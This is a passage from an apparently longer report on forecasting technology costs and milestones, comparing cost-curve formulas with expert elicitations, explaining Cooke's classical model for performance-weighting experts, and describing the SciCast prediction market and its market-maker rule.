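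Milk is an awkward case for Wright's law. In the same data, its cost fell about 2% a year while cumulative production grew only 0.7% a year. The fitted formula implies that milk gets 83% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which takes about a century at that growth rate. Something other than production experience was presumably making milk cheaper. Whether production causes costs to fall matters to governments, because subsidising production lowers costs only if it does. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, note that causation could also run the other way, with people buying more of a technology because it has become cheaper.

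The yearly trend and Wright's law give different cost forecasts when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Extending the yearly trend gives solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law with slower growth gives $12 to $15. The battery forecast puts packs at $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, compared with about $100 in 2024. That drop takes only four doublings of cumulative production, or six years at the present rate, so the forecast also implies that growth slows sharply.

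Either formula can also produce a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for Moore's law using data on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it falls by an average amount plus or minus a random shock. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, and the analyst has estimated the trend from *m* years of data (a different *m* from the one above). The error of a forecast *t* years ahead then has a variance of

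*K*² × (*t* + *t*² / *m*)

The first term comes from new shocks accumulating, and the second from error in estimating the trend. With ten years of data and yearly shocks of about 10%, the 90% range around the $28 forecast is roughly $13 to $58. The width of that range is based on past shocks, whereas an expert has to imagine future ones.

### Testing both against 2019 costs

Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon made the first systematic comparison of expert estimates and cost curves. They gathered 25 data sets from expert elicitations conducted between 2007 and 2016. They also ran four models based on Wright's law or Moore's law from past starting dates, and compared all the forecasts with costs in 2019. Only six technologies had both expert forecasts and actual costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore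 wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen.

The models' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, though some of the experts' ranges contained it and coverage varied among the models. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both the experts' and the models' median forecasts tended to underestimate progress, with medians higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

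Some of the models' advantage in coverage may have come from wider ranges. When Meng and colleagues forecast the 2030 costs of ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The medians are better evidence of skill, because widening a range doesn't make its median more accurate.

Five out of six is not much evidence, though. If the two approaches were equally good and the technologies were independent, the models would win at least five of six comparisons 11% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because two of the technologies are kinds of wind power and two are kinds of electrolysis cell. No forecast ran for more than ten years. According to CMCC's account, Meng and colleagues said the result doesn't show that models are better for all or most technologies.

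*Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) discusses the possibility that experts dwell on obstacles and underestimate how quickly experience builds up. In an extreme example, about 1,100 expert forecasts together pointed to a battery pack price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, which the market reached in 2024. But pessimism can't fully explain the errors in 2019, because the formulas also forecast costs that were too high. The sector-wide changes that Meng and colleagues suspected would explain both sets of errors.

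### The wind panels of 2015 and 2020

Wiser and colleagues surveyed wind experts twice, in 2015 and 2020, so they could examine the cost forecasts more closely. The first panel forecast costs for 2020, 2030 and 2050. Between 2014 and 2019, the levelized cost of wind power fell by 28 to 36% onshore and 28 to 49% offshore, depending on the source. These declines were larger than the median expert had forecast even in the low-cost case, which was meant to have only a 10% chance of being too high. Wiser and colleagues caution that five years may be too soon to judge forecasts that run to 2050, but the forecasts for the early years were clearly too high.

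Cheaper finance and materials, which the organisers had told the experts to ignore, explain only a small part of the onshore error, perhaps 5% of the levelized cost. Turbines also grew faster than expected. The panel expected the typical offshore turbine in Europe to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030, but it had already reached 7 by 2019. Many governments also replaced fixed payments for wind power with auctions, which forced developers to compete on price.

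The questionnaire may have contributed, because it included a ready-made figure for the 2014 cost and most people kept it, perhaps to save time. In 2020, every expert had to supply a starting cost.

A cost curve would have predicted the cost of onshore wind no better than the experts did. Historically, the cost had fallen by 10 to 20% with each doubling of capacity, and the median expert's forecast was consistent with that. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost fell by 35 to 46% per doubling. For offshore wind, a curve would probably have done worse than the experts. Some studies showed costs rising from 2000 to 2014, so extending the trend would have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected a fall, though a much smaller one than occurred. According to Quartz, Gambhir found that the global average cost of offshore wind fell faster than in any of the 2014 forecasts he checked.

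These findings limit what anyone can conclude from the models' better overall score in the 2019 test. A formula fitted to past costs is hard to outperform while the trend lasts, but the offshore experts anticipated a change in trend, which such a formula cannot do.

On the 2015 panel, the experts picked out beforehand as leaders tended to be more accurate about offshore wind, while those with broad knowledge of the industry or of several regions tended to be more accurate about onshore wind. The kind of organisation they worked for made no difference. The more accurate experts also expected lower costs and left a wider gap between their low and median cases. Costs collapsed during the period, so optimists were bound to score well, and this is weak evidence that they will do better next time.

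The 2020 panel's cost forecasts for 2050 were lower than the first panel's by 43% for onshore wind, 54% for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed, and 45% for floating ones. The 2020 panel started from a lower current cost but expected roughly the same percentage fall from there as the first panel had. Its median forecasts of a 37 to 49% fall between 2019 and 2050 amount to about 1.5 to 2% a year, whereas onshore costs had just fallen by 6 to 9% a year.

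That could still be right if the rapid fall was a one-off. For onshore wind, the forecasts imply that costs will fall by about 13% per doubling, which is back within the historical range. Baumgärtner and Farmer's data also give reasons to expect slower progress. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but average spending on everything else needed to build an onshore wind farm, such as installation and permits, has not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast an average onshore cost of about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35.

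The 2020 panel also made forecasts for 2025, but the actual cost of wind power in that year is a poor test of them, because interest rates have risen sharply since 2022. Baumgärtner and Farmer's cost formula shows how much this matters:

levelized cost = (investment × yearly repayment rate + yearly upkeep) / yearly output

Suppose a wind farm costs $1,400 per kilowatt to build and $42 per kilowatt a year to maintain, and runs at 35% of its full capacity on average. Its electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour if investors require 8% of their investment back each year, and $59 if they require 10%. If that requirement rose from 8% to 10% after the forecast, an expert who correctly forecast every improvement in turbines would appear to have been 18% too optimistic. A fair score would use the 2025 cost recalculated at 2019 interest rates and materials prices, because the organisers had again told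 the panel to assume that these would not change.

### Bringing in people who know about policy

Most engineers are not experts in auctions or cheap finance, and elicitations usually do little to make up for this. According to Gambhir and colleagues, most elicitations ask how costs would respond to different levels of research funding, although costs also depend on how much of the technology is built.

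Savage and colleagues propose asking two groups in turn. Technical experts first judge how the technology itself could develop. People who study policy and technology adoption then consider what could speed it up or hold it back, such as a new subsidy or public opposition. The technical experts see these judgments and can revise their forecasts, and the exchange continues over further rounds. This procedure gives participants information they probably lacked, whereas a Delphi panel shows them the opinions of people much like themselves.

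The evidence comes from a pilot study that tested one part of the procedure, not the full exchange between the two groups. Some forecasters received briefings on the policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology, and others received no help. Those with briefings gave wider ranges, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their forecasts became more accurate.

If experts' 90% ranges contain the true value only 55% of the time, and their errors are normally distributed around zero, the ranges need to be about 2.2 times as wide. If the medians are also consistently too high, as they were for wind in 2015, the whole range has to move down as well. Briefings on auctions might have produced such a shift, but only if the people writing them had anticipated the auctions.

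### Technologies without a long production record

Defenders of expert judgment can argue that the 2019 test suited the formulas, since solar modules are mass-produced and have decades of cost data. A nuclear plant is a huge construction project, and a new kind of plant may have no cost data. Gambhir and colleagues point out that forecasters overestimated how far nuclear costs would fall in the 2010s and underestimated the fall in offshore wind costs.

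The objection is partly right, because even for technologies with long records, the learning rate depends heavily on which years and places an analyst uses. Gambhir and colleagues show estimates for solar power ranging from 10% to 47% per doubling across 13 studies. After five doublings, a $100 panel would cost $59 at the lowest rate and $4 at the highest. For onshore wind, the estimates range from −11%, meaning that costs rose, to 32%.

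Treating a whole project as one product can also mislead. Suppose the $1,400 wind farm consists of $700 for the turbine, which gets 4% cheaper every year, and $700 for other costs that never change. After 25 years, the total would be about $950. A forecaster who extended the 3% average yearly fall in total wind investment costs would get about $650.

Baumgärtner and Farmer found that solar costs other than the module, which include both equipment and installation, also fell by about 12% a year, so it is too simple to say that factory-made parts get cheaper and work on site doesn't. Formulas also don't have to predict rapid falls for every technology. In the forecasts for 2030 by Meng and colleagues, the models gave lower costs than the experts for more modular technologies, meaning those built from many small standard units, and higher costs for less modular ones. If nuclear power and similar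 technologies keep disappointing, the formulas may be more accurate than the experts there too, which should be possible to check in 2030.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that changes in the technology itself are harder to capture in any mathematical description of costs. For example, the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law well for a time, but a curve for one car design doesn't predict the cost of a substantially different one.

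Analysts may not know which production to count when they forecast the cost of a young technology. *The structure of technological learning* found that forecasts for electrolysis equipment can differ materially with the same learning rate, depending on how much is learned across regions and designs. Suppose world production of all designs grows 16-fold while production of one design only doubles. With a 20% learning rate, that design will cost 41% of its present price if its makers learn from all production, and 80% if they learn only from their own.

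Tests on dozens of technologies with good data also leave out most of the failures, because a technology gets a long cost record only if people keep making it. A forecaster who assumes that a new technology will follow the same path as the ones tested is partly assuming that it will succeed. Forecasters have expected too much of green hydrogen and direct air capture, as a later section describes.

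For technologies with no production record, experts are often the only source of information. But *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* points out that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction. One way around this is to ask experts something they can judge now. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex the parts of a technology are and how much they have to be customised for each site. The analyst then forecasts the cost using the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings.

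Sievert and colleagues checked the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. This is promising, but wide ranges overlap more easily, and the costs of all three technologies were already known. Experts who know that solar panels became cheap may be more likely to see them as simple.

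## Weighting experts by tested performance: Cooke's classical model

A plain average weights the most overconfident expert on a panel the same as the most careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts first and then weights them by their results. It is called the *classical model* because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to be tested against data, as in classical statistics.

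### From test questions to weights

The test consists of *seed questions*, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers do, or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. Experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in the US in 2016. The answer was 200. A good expert need not know the exact number but should be able to give a sensible range.

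For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin in the long run, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the statistic that measures the mismatch:

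*r* = 2*M* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

Here *M* is the number of seed questions, *p*ₖ is the expected share of true values in bin *k*, and *s*ₖ is the observed share. The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. If the observed and expected shares match in every bin, *r* is zero.

The *calibration score*, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a value of *r* at least as large as the one observed. Analysts read it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's probabilities are almost certainly wrong. An expert whose ranges always contain the truth but whose medians are always too high will also score badly, so the score reflects errors that don't show up in interval coverage.

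To discourage very wide ranges, a second score measures how concentrated the answers are. The analyst finds the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel gave (and, for a seed question, the true value), extends that range by 10% at each end, and spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin. The *information score* for one question is

*I* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *g*ₖ)

where *g*ₖ is the fraction of the whole range that bin *k* covers. The analyst then averages it over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. But percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, despite the wide range, because they pack 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

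The weight of expert *e* is proportional to the product of the two scores:

*w*ₑ = *C*ₑ*I*ₑ / Σ *C*ⱼ*I*ⱼ

The sum runs over every expert *j* whose calibration score is at least the cut-off *α*. Experts below the cut-off get zero weight. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' probability densities, *f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₑ*f*ₑ(*x*), where *f*ₑ(*x*) is expert *e*'s probability density at *x*.

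Information scores within a panel typically vary by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude, as Cooke (2022) notes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. An expert's weight therefore depends mostly on calibration, and giving precise estimates can't make up for poor calibration.

### An example with ten seed questions

Suppose three invented experts answer ten seed questions and then give dates for a technology milestone. The cut-off is 0.05.

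| | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 1, 4 |
| Test statistic *r* | 0.9 | 6.2 | 27.3 |
| Calibration score *C* | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.000005 |
| Information score *I* | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Weight | 85% | 15% | 0 |
| Milestone: 5%, 50%, 95% | 2032, 2050, 2090 | 2030, 2036, 2045 | 2029, 2031, 2033 |

Boris's statistic is 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.2 ln 4) = 6.2. His 90% ranges contained six of the ten true values, and Clara's contained two. If the two had equal information scores and there were no cut-off, Boris's weight would be about 19,000 times Clara's.

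Equal weights give a median date of 2035 for the milestone, with a 90% range of 2029 to 2083. The classical model gives most of the weight to Anna, which moves the median to 2047 and the range to 2031 to 2089.

A cut-off above 0.10 would leave only Anna. The weights need some cut-off to reward honest answers in the long run, but statistical theory doesn't determine its value. Many analysts try every value and keep the one that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score (*C* × *I*) on the seed questions. Cooke notes that this usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Other analysts fix the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight. A variant called item weights uses each expert's information score on the question at hand, so experts have more influence on questions where they give narrower ranges.

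Ten seed questions are enough to distinguish Boris from Clara, but not two experts of similar quality. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), Cooke simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and an overconfident one whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher calibration score 14% of the time with ten seed questions and 24% with five.

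An expert can also score lower for getting medians exactly right. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one of them got four medians exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences and recommend at least 15 seed questions.

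### Performance weights against equal weights

Organisations have used the classical model in dozens of studies on subjects such as ice sheets and food-borne disease. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. The usual standard for statistical accuracy is a calibration score of at least 0.05, which a well-calibrated expert would miss about one time in 20.

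Simple pooling corrects much of the experts' overconfidence, because averaging their probabilities widens the ranges. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Across 74 studies, only 6.7% of pooled forecasts, equally and unequally weighted, scored that low. Performance weights therefore have little room to improve calibration, and their main benefit has to be narrower ranges.

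*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the combined scores of performance-weighted and equally weighted pools. The performance-weighted pool scored higher in all but one of the 33 studies, and with one set of weights per study, its score was typically 3.4 times as high. In the exception, a study labelled Nebraska, the top-ranked expert had a calibration score of only 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the equally weighted pool.

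This comparison favours performance weights because it uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. The best test would score the pooled forecasts on the questions the study was commissioned to answer, but those answers seldom become known. Colson and Cooke used cross-validation instead. They set the weights from 80% of a study's seed questions, scored both pools on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. With ten seed questions there are 45 splits, each with eight questions for setting the weights and two for testing.

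Performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, that many wins would occur about one time in 1,000. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42 of them, with a typical advantage of a factor of 1.6.

Those wins came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so neither score is worrying. However, most splits leave only two or three questions for the test, too few to reveal much overconfidence. Equal weights are probably the better choice for someone who cares only about calibration. Performance weights suit someone who would accept slightly worse calibration for much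 more precise forecasts, and the combined score reflects that preference.

The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which could be split in 560 ways for cross-validation. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% across the splits. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the general procedure and not any particular set of weights.

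### Whether the differences between experts are luck

If experts differ only by luck, there is no point in weighting them. Cooke and colleagues tested whether this was so by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among the panel's members, so that every "expert" in the new panel was a mixture of real people. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If some experts really are better than others, the shuffled panels should have fewer very good and very bad members, because shuffling spreads the worst experts' mistakes across the panel.

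In 42 of the 49 studies, the average calibration score was higher in the real panel than in the median shuffled panel. In 20 studies it was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, and luck alone would produce that result in only two or three. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gives a probability of about 3 in a trillion that luck alone would produce such results. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

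This is strong evidence that some experts did consistently better than others on the seed questions. It rules out luck that varies from question to question, but not a cause that affected one person throughout, such as misunderstanding percentiles or getting seed questions that happened to suit their specialty. An advantage from well-suited seed questions could disappear on the questions the study is meant to answer.

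### Clemen's objections

Robert Clemen, the main early critic, asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) whether the weights encourage experts to answer each question honestly and whether the method works on new questions.

The classical model gives experts an incentive to be honest only over a long run of questions. Some scoring rules, including the Brier score, reward honesty on every question, but Cooke thinks they should not be used to choose experts. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) imagined two weather forecasters who each give a probability of rain, from 5% to 95%, on each of 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. It always rains when the second gives a probability above 50% and never rains when the second gives one below 50%. The second is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

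Cooke concludes from this that adding up scores for single questions can reward bad probabilities. But the second forecaster separates the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern would prefer those forecasts. The example is a better argument against taking the second forecaster's percentages literally than against giving them a high weight as a forecaster.

Clemen tested the method on new questions by removing one seed question at a time, using the rest to set the weights, and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, but they would do better in at least that many about 21% of the time by chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng,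 2009) reports no significant difference in a larger set of 40 studies. Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those in the original studies, so this last result is hard to assess.

Cooke's main reply is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it shifts weight towards experts who got that question wrong. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weights, and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pooled probability of heads rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail that was removed. Similarly, removing one of the heads lowers the pooled probability of heads to 32%. Over all ten tosses,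 the pool's probability for the actual results falls to about a hundredth of what it is with equal weights.

The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on an exact tie. With eight heads and two tails, the removed toss would usually have agreed with most of the others, and the pool would usually have predicted it well. Averaged over many sets of tosses, the method gives a fair estimate of how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth. The classical model's calibration score is calculated over a whole set of questions, so this doesn't settle whether the method is biased, but the bias is less clear than Cooke's example suggests.

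Better evidence comes from a test that Cooke ran on 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions. Cooke split the questions in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about one time in 800. This result and the later cross-validation make it unlikely that the advantage exists only on the questions used to set the weights. Clemen's doubt about the size of the advantage has held up better, since more than half of the apparent advantage disappeared on held-out questions.

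### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Another dispute is about the pooling itself. The classical model averages the experts' probabilities. The alternative is to average their quantiles (here the 5th percentiles, the medians and the 95th percentiles), which gives much narrower ranges when experts disagree, as in the energy example in the previous section. Averaging quantiles can also move the median. With equal weights, Anna, Boris and Clara's forecasts combine as follows:

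| Method | 5% | Median | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 2029 | 2035 | 2083 |
| Average the dates | 2030 | 2039 | 2056 |

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) defended averaging experts' quantiles rather than their probabilities. They proved that both methods give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the smaller spread. When they tested both on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, averaging quantiles did better, even where averaging probabilities had already produced overconfident forecasts.

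Cooke and colleagues call averaging experts' quantiles a severe mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022), quantile averages had calibration scores below 0.05 in 28 of 49 studies. Equally weighted averages of probabilities scored that low in two studies, and performance-weighted ones in three.

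The two sets of results are compatible. Economists forecasting next year's growth work from much the same data, so their ranges presumably overlap, and averaging the endpoints does little harm. The experts on many of Cooke's panels disagreed far more. Experts forecasting distant technologies disagree in a similar way, so averaging their probabilities is safer than averaging their endpoints.

A compromise is to take the median of the experts' probabilities at each date instead of the mean. In the example, this gives a median date of 2036 and a range of 2030 to 2045, which leaves out most of Anna's forecast. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that this method is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. The experts on Cooke's panels were seldom well calibrated.

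Averaging the experts' best guesses without asking for ranges has the same weakness. On the ground-beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled curves were close to the true answer of 200. A few very high guesses can pull up an average of medians but have less effect on the median of a pooled curve.

Across 570 such forecasts, averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted pool's and 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted pool's. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for whole ranges and pooling them. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about another 12%, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

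### What it can do for milestone dates

Forecasts of milestone dates are usually reported as a median, and judging by that 12%, weighting may not improve the median much. The seed questions are a bigger problem. Hanea and Nane argue that they should have exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because there is no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. In two studies, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the links between quantities.

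The ideal seed questions for a milestone forecast would therefore ask for the dates of other milestones in the same field, with answers known shortly after the elicitation. But milestones reached within a few months are mostly small steps already under way. Scoring only the milestones reached in time also favours experts who expect everything early, as the first section explains. Asking about past milestones avoids the wait, but specialists may remember the dates, in which case the questions would test their memory.

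Organisers can instead ask for figures they will soon have, such as next year's battery price or the number of chips sold last quarter. This would probably catch someone like Clara, since an expert whose ranges are far too narrow for next year is unlikely to be more careful about 2050. It would be a much weaker test of whether Anna or Boris understands what happens over 25 years, when the outcome depends on funding and on obstacles nobody has met yet.

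Technology questions also tend to break the assumption that seed questions are independent. Suppose the organisers of the 2015 wind survey had used ten wind costs for 2019 as seed questions. Costs fell faster than almost anyone expected, so a careful expert might have had five true values in the lowest bin and the other five just below the median. That expert's calibration score would be about 0.00002, far below any usual cut-off, even though a single surprise could have put all ten values below the median. An expert who had just been optimistic about wind would have received most of the weight. Seed questions from several unrelated technologies would reduce this problem, but they would be further from the subject of the forecast.

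The method is also demanding. Hanea and Nane advise using at least 15 seed questions, and they assume a workshop of a day or more. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing questionnaires to many experts if the aim is to measure uncertainty. The classical model therefore suits a panel of ten people better than a survey of a thousand.

Technology organisations were among the classical model's first users. *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview with Cooke, traces early applications to ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technology centre, and to nuclear safety. One of the ESTEC studies was in Cooke's split-half test, where performance weights won on one half of the questions and lost on the other.

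None of the 58 later studies that Cooke lists, from 2006 to 2021, has a label that refers to the arrival date of a technology. The closest appear to be economic and energy forecasts, and their results on the seed questions are mixed. In a study labelled Puig-GDP, performance weights had a combined score of 0.92, against 0.03 for equal weights. In Puig-oil, equal weights scored higher, at 0.18 against 0.08. Performance weights also scored higher in a study labelled GDP2300, at 0.48 against 0.10, but if the label refers to the year 2300, it will be centuries before anyone can check whether they improved the forecast.

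## Prediction markets on technology: SciCast and the real-money exchanges

Cooke's method needs an analyst to test the experts and calculate their weights. In a prediction market, trading sets the weights, because people who forecast well gain money and can move prices further, while people who forecast badly run out. SciCast was the most ambitious attempt to apply this to technology. George Mason University launched it in January 2014 with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and called it the largest science and technology prediction market in the world.

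### Who used SciCast and what they forecast

SciCast replaced DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that the same team had run from September 2011 to May 2013. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, reported that DAGGRE had about 300 users a month and 100 questions at a time, and they planned for ten times as many of both on SciCast. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the engineers' society IEEE helped find specialists. Twardy (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*, counted 10,000 participants, who made 130,000 forecasts (about 13 each) on 1,200 questions in 540 days.

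IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes the aim as forecasting significant technical milestones, but many of the questions were about smaller events. The examples it gives include what the consumer version of Google Glass would cost, whether the next version of Windows would recognise gestures, and when someone would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna.

SciCast users traded with points. Robin Hanson, the George Mason economist who devised the trading system, regretted in *Announcing* (2014) that the team wasn't allowed to pay them or give prizes. The rules later changed, and *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) reports that small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. From November 2014 to March 2015 the team rewarded accuracy instead, giving each of the top 15 participants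 $2,250 to spend at Amazon and each of the next 135 $225.

SciCast closed in June 2015 after losing its main funding, the same month IARPA's programme was due to end. The team hoped to reopen it that autumn with a new sponsor, but didn't.

### A market maker that always trades

On an ordinary exchange, a buyer has to find a seller. This works badly when a few hundred active users are spread over hundreds of questions, because someone with useful information may find nobody to trade with. SciCast used an automated market maker, a program that will always buy or sell at a price it calculates. Hanson's formula for that price is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. For a yes-or-no question, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give it as

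price of "yes" = *e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares traders have bought, and *b* is the liquidity, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price. Each share pays one point if its answer is correct.

If *b* is 100, a trader who wants to move the price from 50% to 60% has to buy 100 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 40.5 "yes" shares. The price rises during the purchase, so the shares cost 22.3 points in total, or about 0.55 each. If the event happens, the shares pay 40.5 points and the trader gains 18.2. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 22.3.

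SciCast users could change the probability directly instead of trading shares. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) states the rule in that form. Someone who changes the probability of an outcome from *p* to *x* receives *b* × ln(*x*/*p*) points if that outcome occurs. In the example, that is 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) = 18.2 points for "yes" and 100 × ln(0.4/0.5) = −22.3 points for "no".

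This rule rewards people for stating what they believe. A trader who thinks the true chance is 70% can expect to gain 6.1 points by moving the price from 50% to 60%, 8.2 by moving it to 70%, and only 5.4 by moving it to 80%. The rule also limits the operator's loss on a yes-or-no question that opens at 50% to *b* × ln 2, or 69.3 points here.

The operator still has to choose the liquidity, *b*. If *b* were 10, the same move from 50% to 60% would take only 2.2 points, so one careless user could swing the price. If it were 10,000, hardly anyone would have enough points to correct a wrong price.

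There is good evidence that the market maker improves accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to a market with Hanson's rule or to one where each trade needed another trader on the other side. Over 147 geopolitical questions, Hanson's rule gave more accurate prices, and its advantage was largest on questions with few traders.

### Linked questions

SciCast's other innovation was that users could link questions. In the university's example, if forecasters expected more honeybee colonies to die over the winter, the forecast for the cherry harvest fell automatically.

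To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 30% chance of heavy bee losses. The chance of a poor cherry harvest is 60% after heavy losses and 20% otherwise, so the overall chance is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. If someone raises the chance of heavy losses to 50%, the chance of a poor harvest rises to 40%, even if no one trades on the harvest itself.

A cherry specialist who knows nothing about bees can change only the 60%. With a liquidity of 100, a specialist who raises it to 80% gains 28.8 points if bee losses are heavy and the harvest is poor, and loses 69.3 if bee losses are heavy but the harvest is good. If bee losses aren't heavy, the specialist neither gains nor loses points. Hanson's is the only rule of its kind that leaves the bee forecast unchanged after such a trade.

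Six hundred yes-or-no questions have 2^600 possible combinations of answers, far too many to store, so the software stored only the direct links between questions and worked out the rest from them. Users who wanted a link that needed a lot of computation had to place a larger bet.

Links could be particularly useful for distant milestones. One SciCast question was whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone by the end of 2017. Any user could write a question about the next US aviation rules on drones and link the two. Some of the uncertainty about the delivery would then be settled years earlier. However, SciCast's accuracy figures cover the whole system and don't show how much the links contributed.

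### How accurate SciCast was

Twardy, who led the project, reported that SciCast had an average error of 0.3 on 619 completed questions, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. The error fell to 0.1 when SciCast offered prizes.

Twardy's slides don't define the error, but two measures would give a coin toss 0.5. One is the distance between the probability and the outcome. On that measure, an error of 0.3 means that SciCast gave an average probability of 70% to whatever happened. The other is a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the version in the first section. On that measure, 0.3 is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 61% every time. Goldstein (2016), in *HFC Proposers' Day*, puts the best methods in IARPA's geopolitical tournament at about 0.15 on this scale, equivalent to 72%. If Twardy's slides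 use this measure, SciCast was considerably less accurate than those methods, though on different questions.

Neither reading shows how hard the questions were. If four in five had resolved "no", someone who answered 20% every time would have scored 0.32 on either measure, almost as good as SciCast. The improvement with prizes is large, and people plausibly took more care when accuracy was rewarded. But the accuracy prizes came late in the project, and the questions in those months may have been easier or closer to settled.

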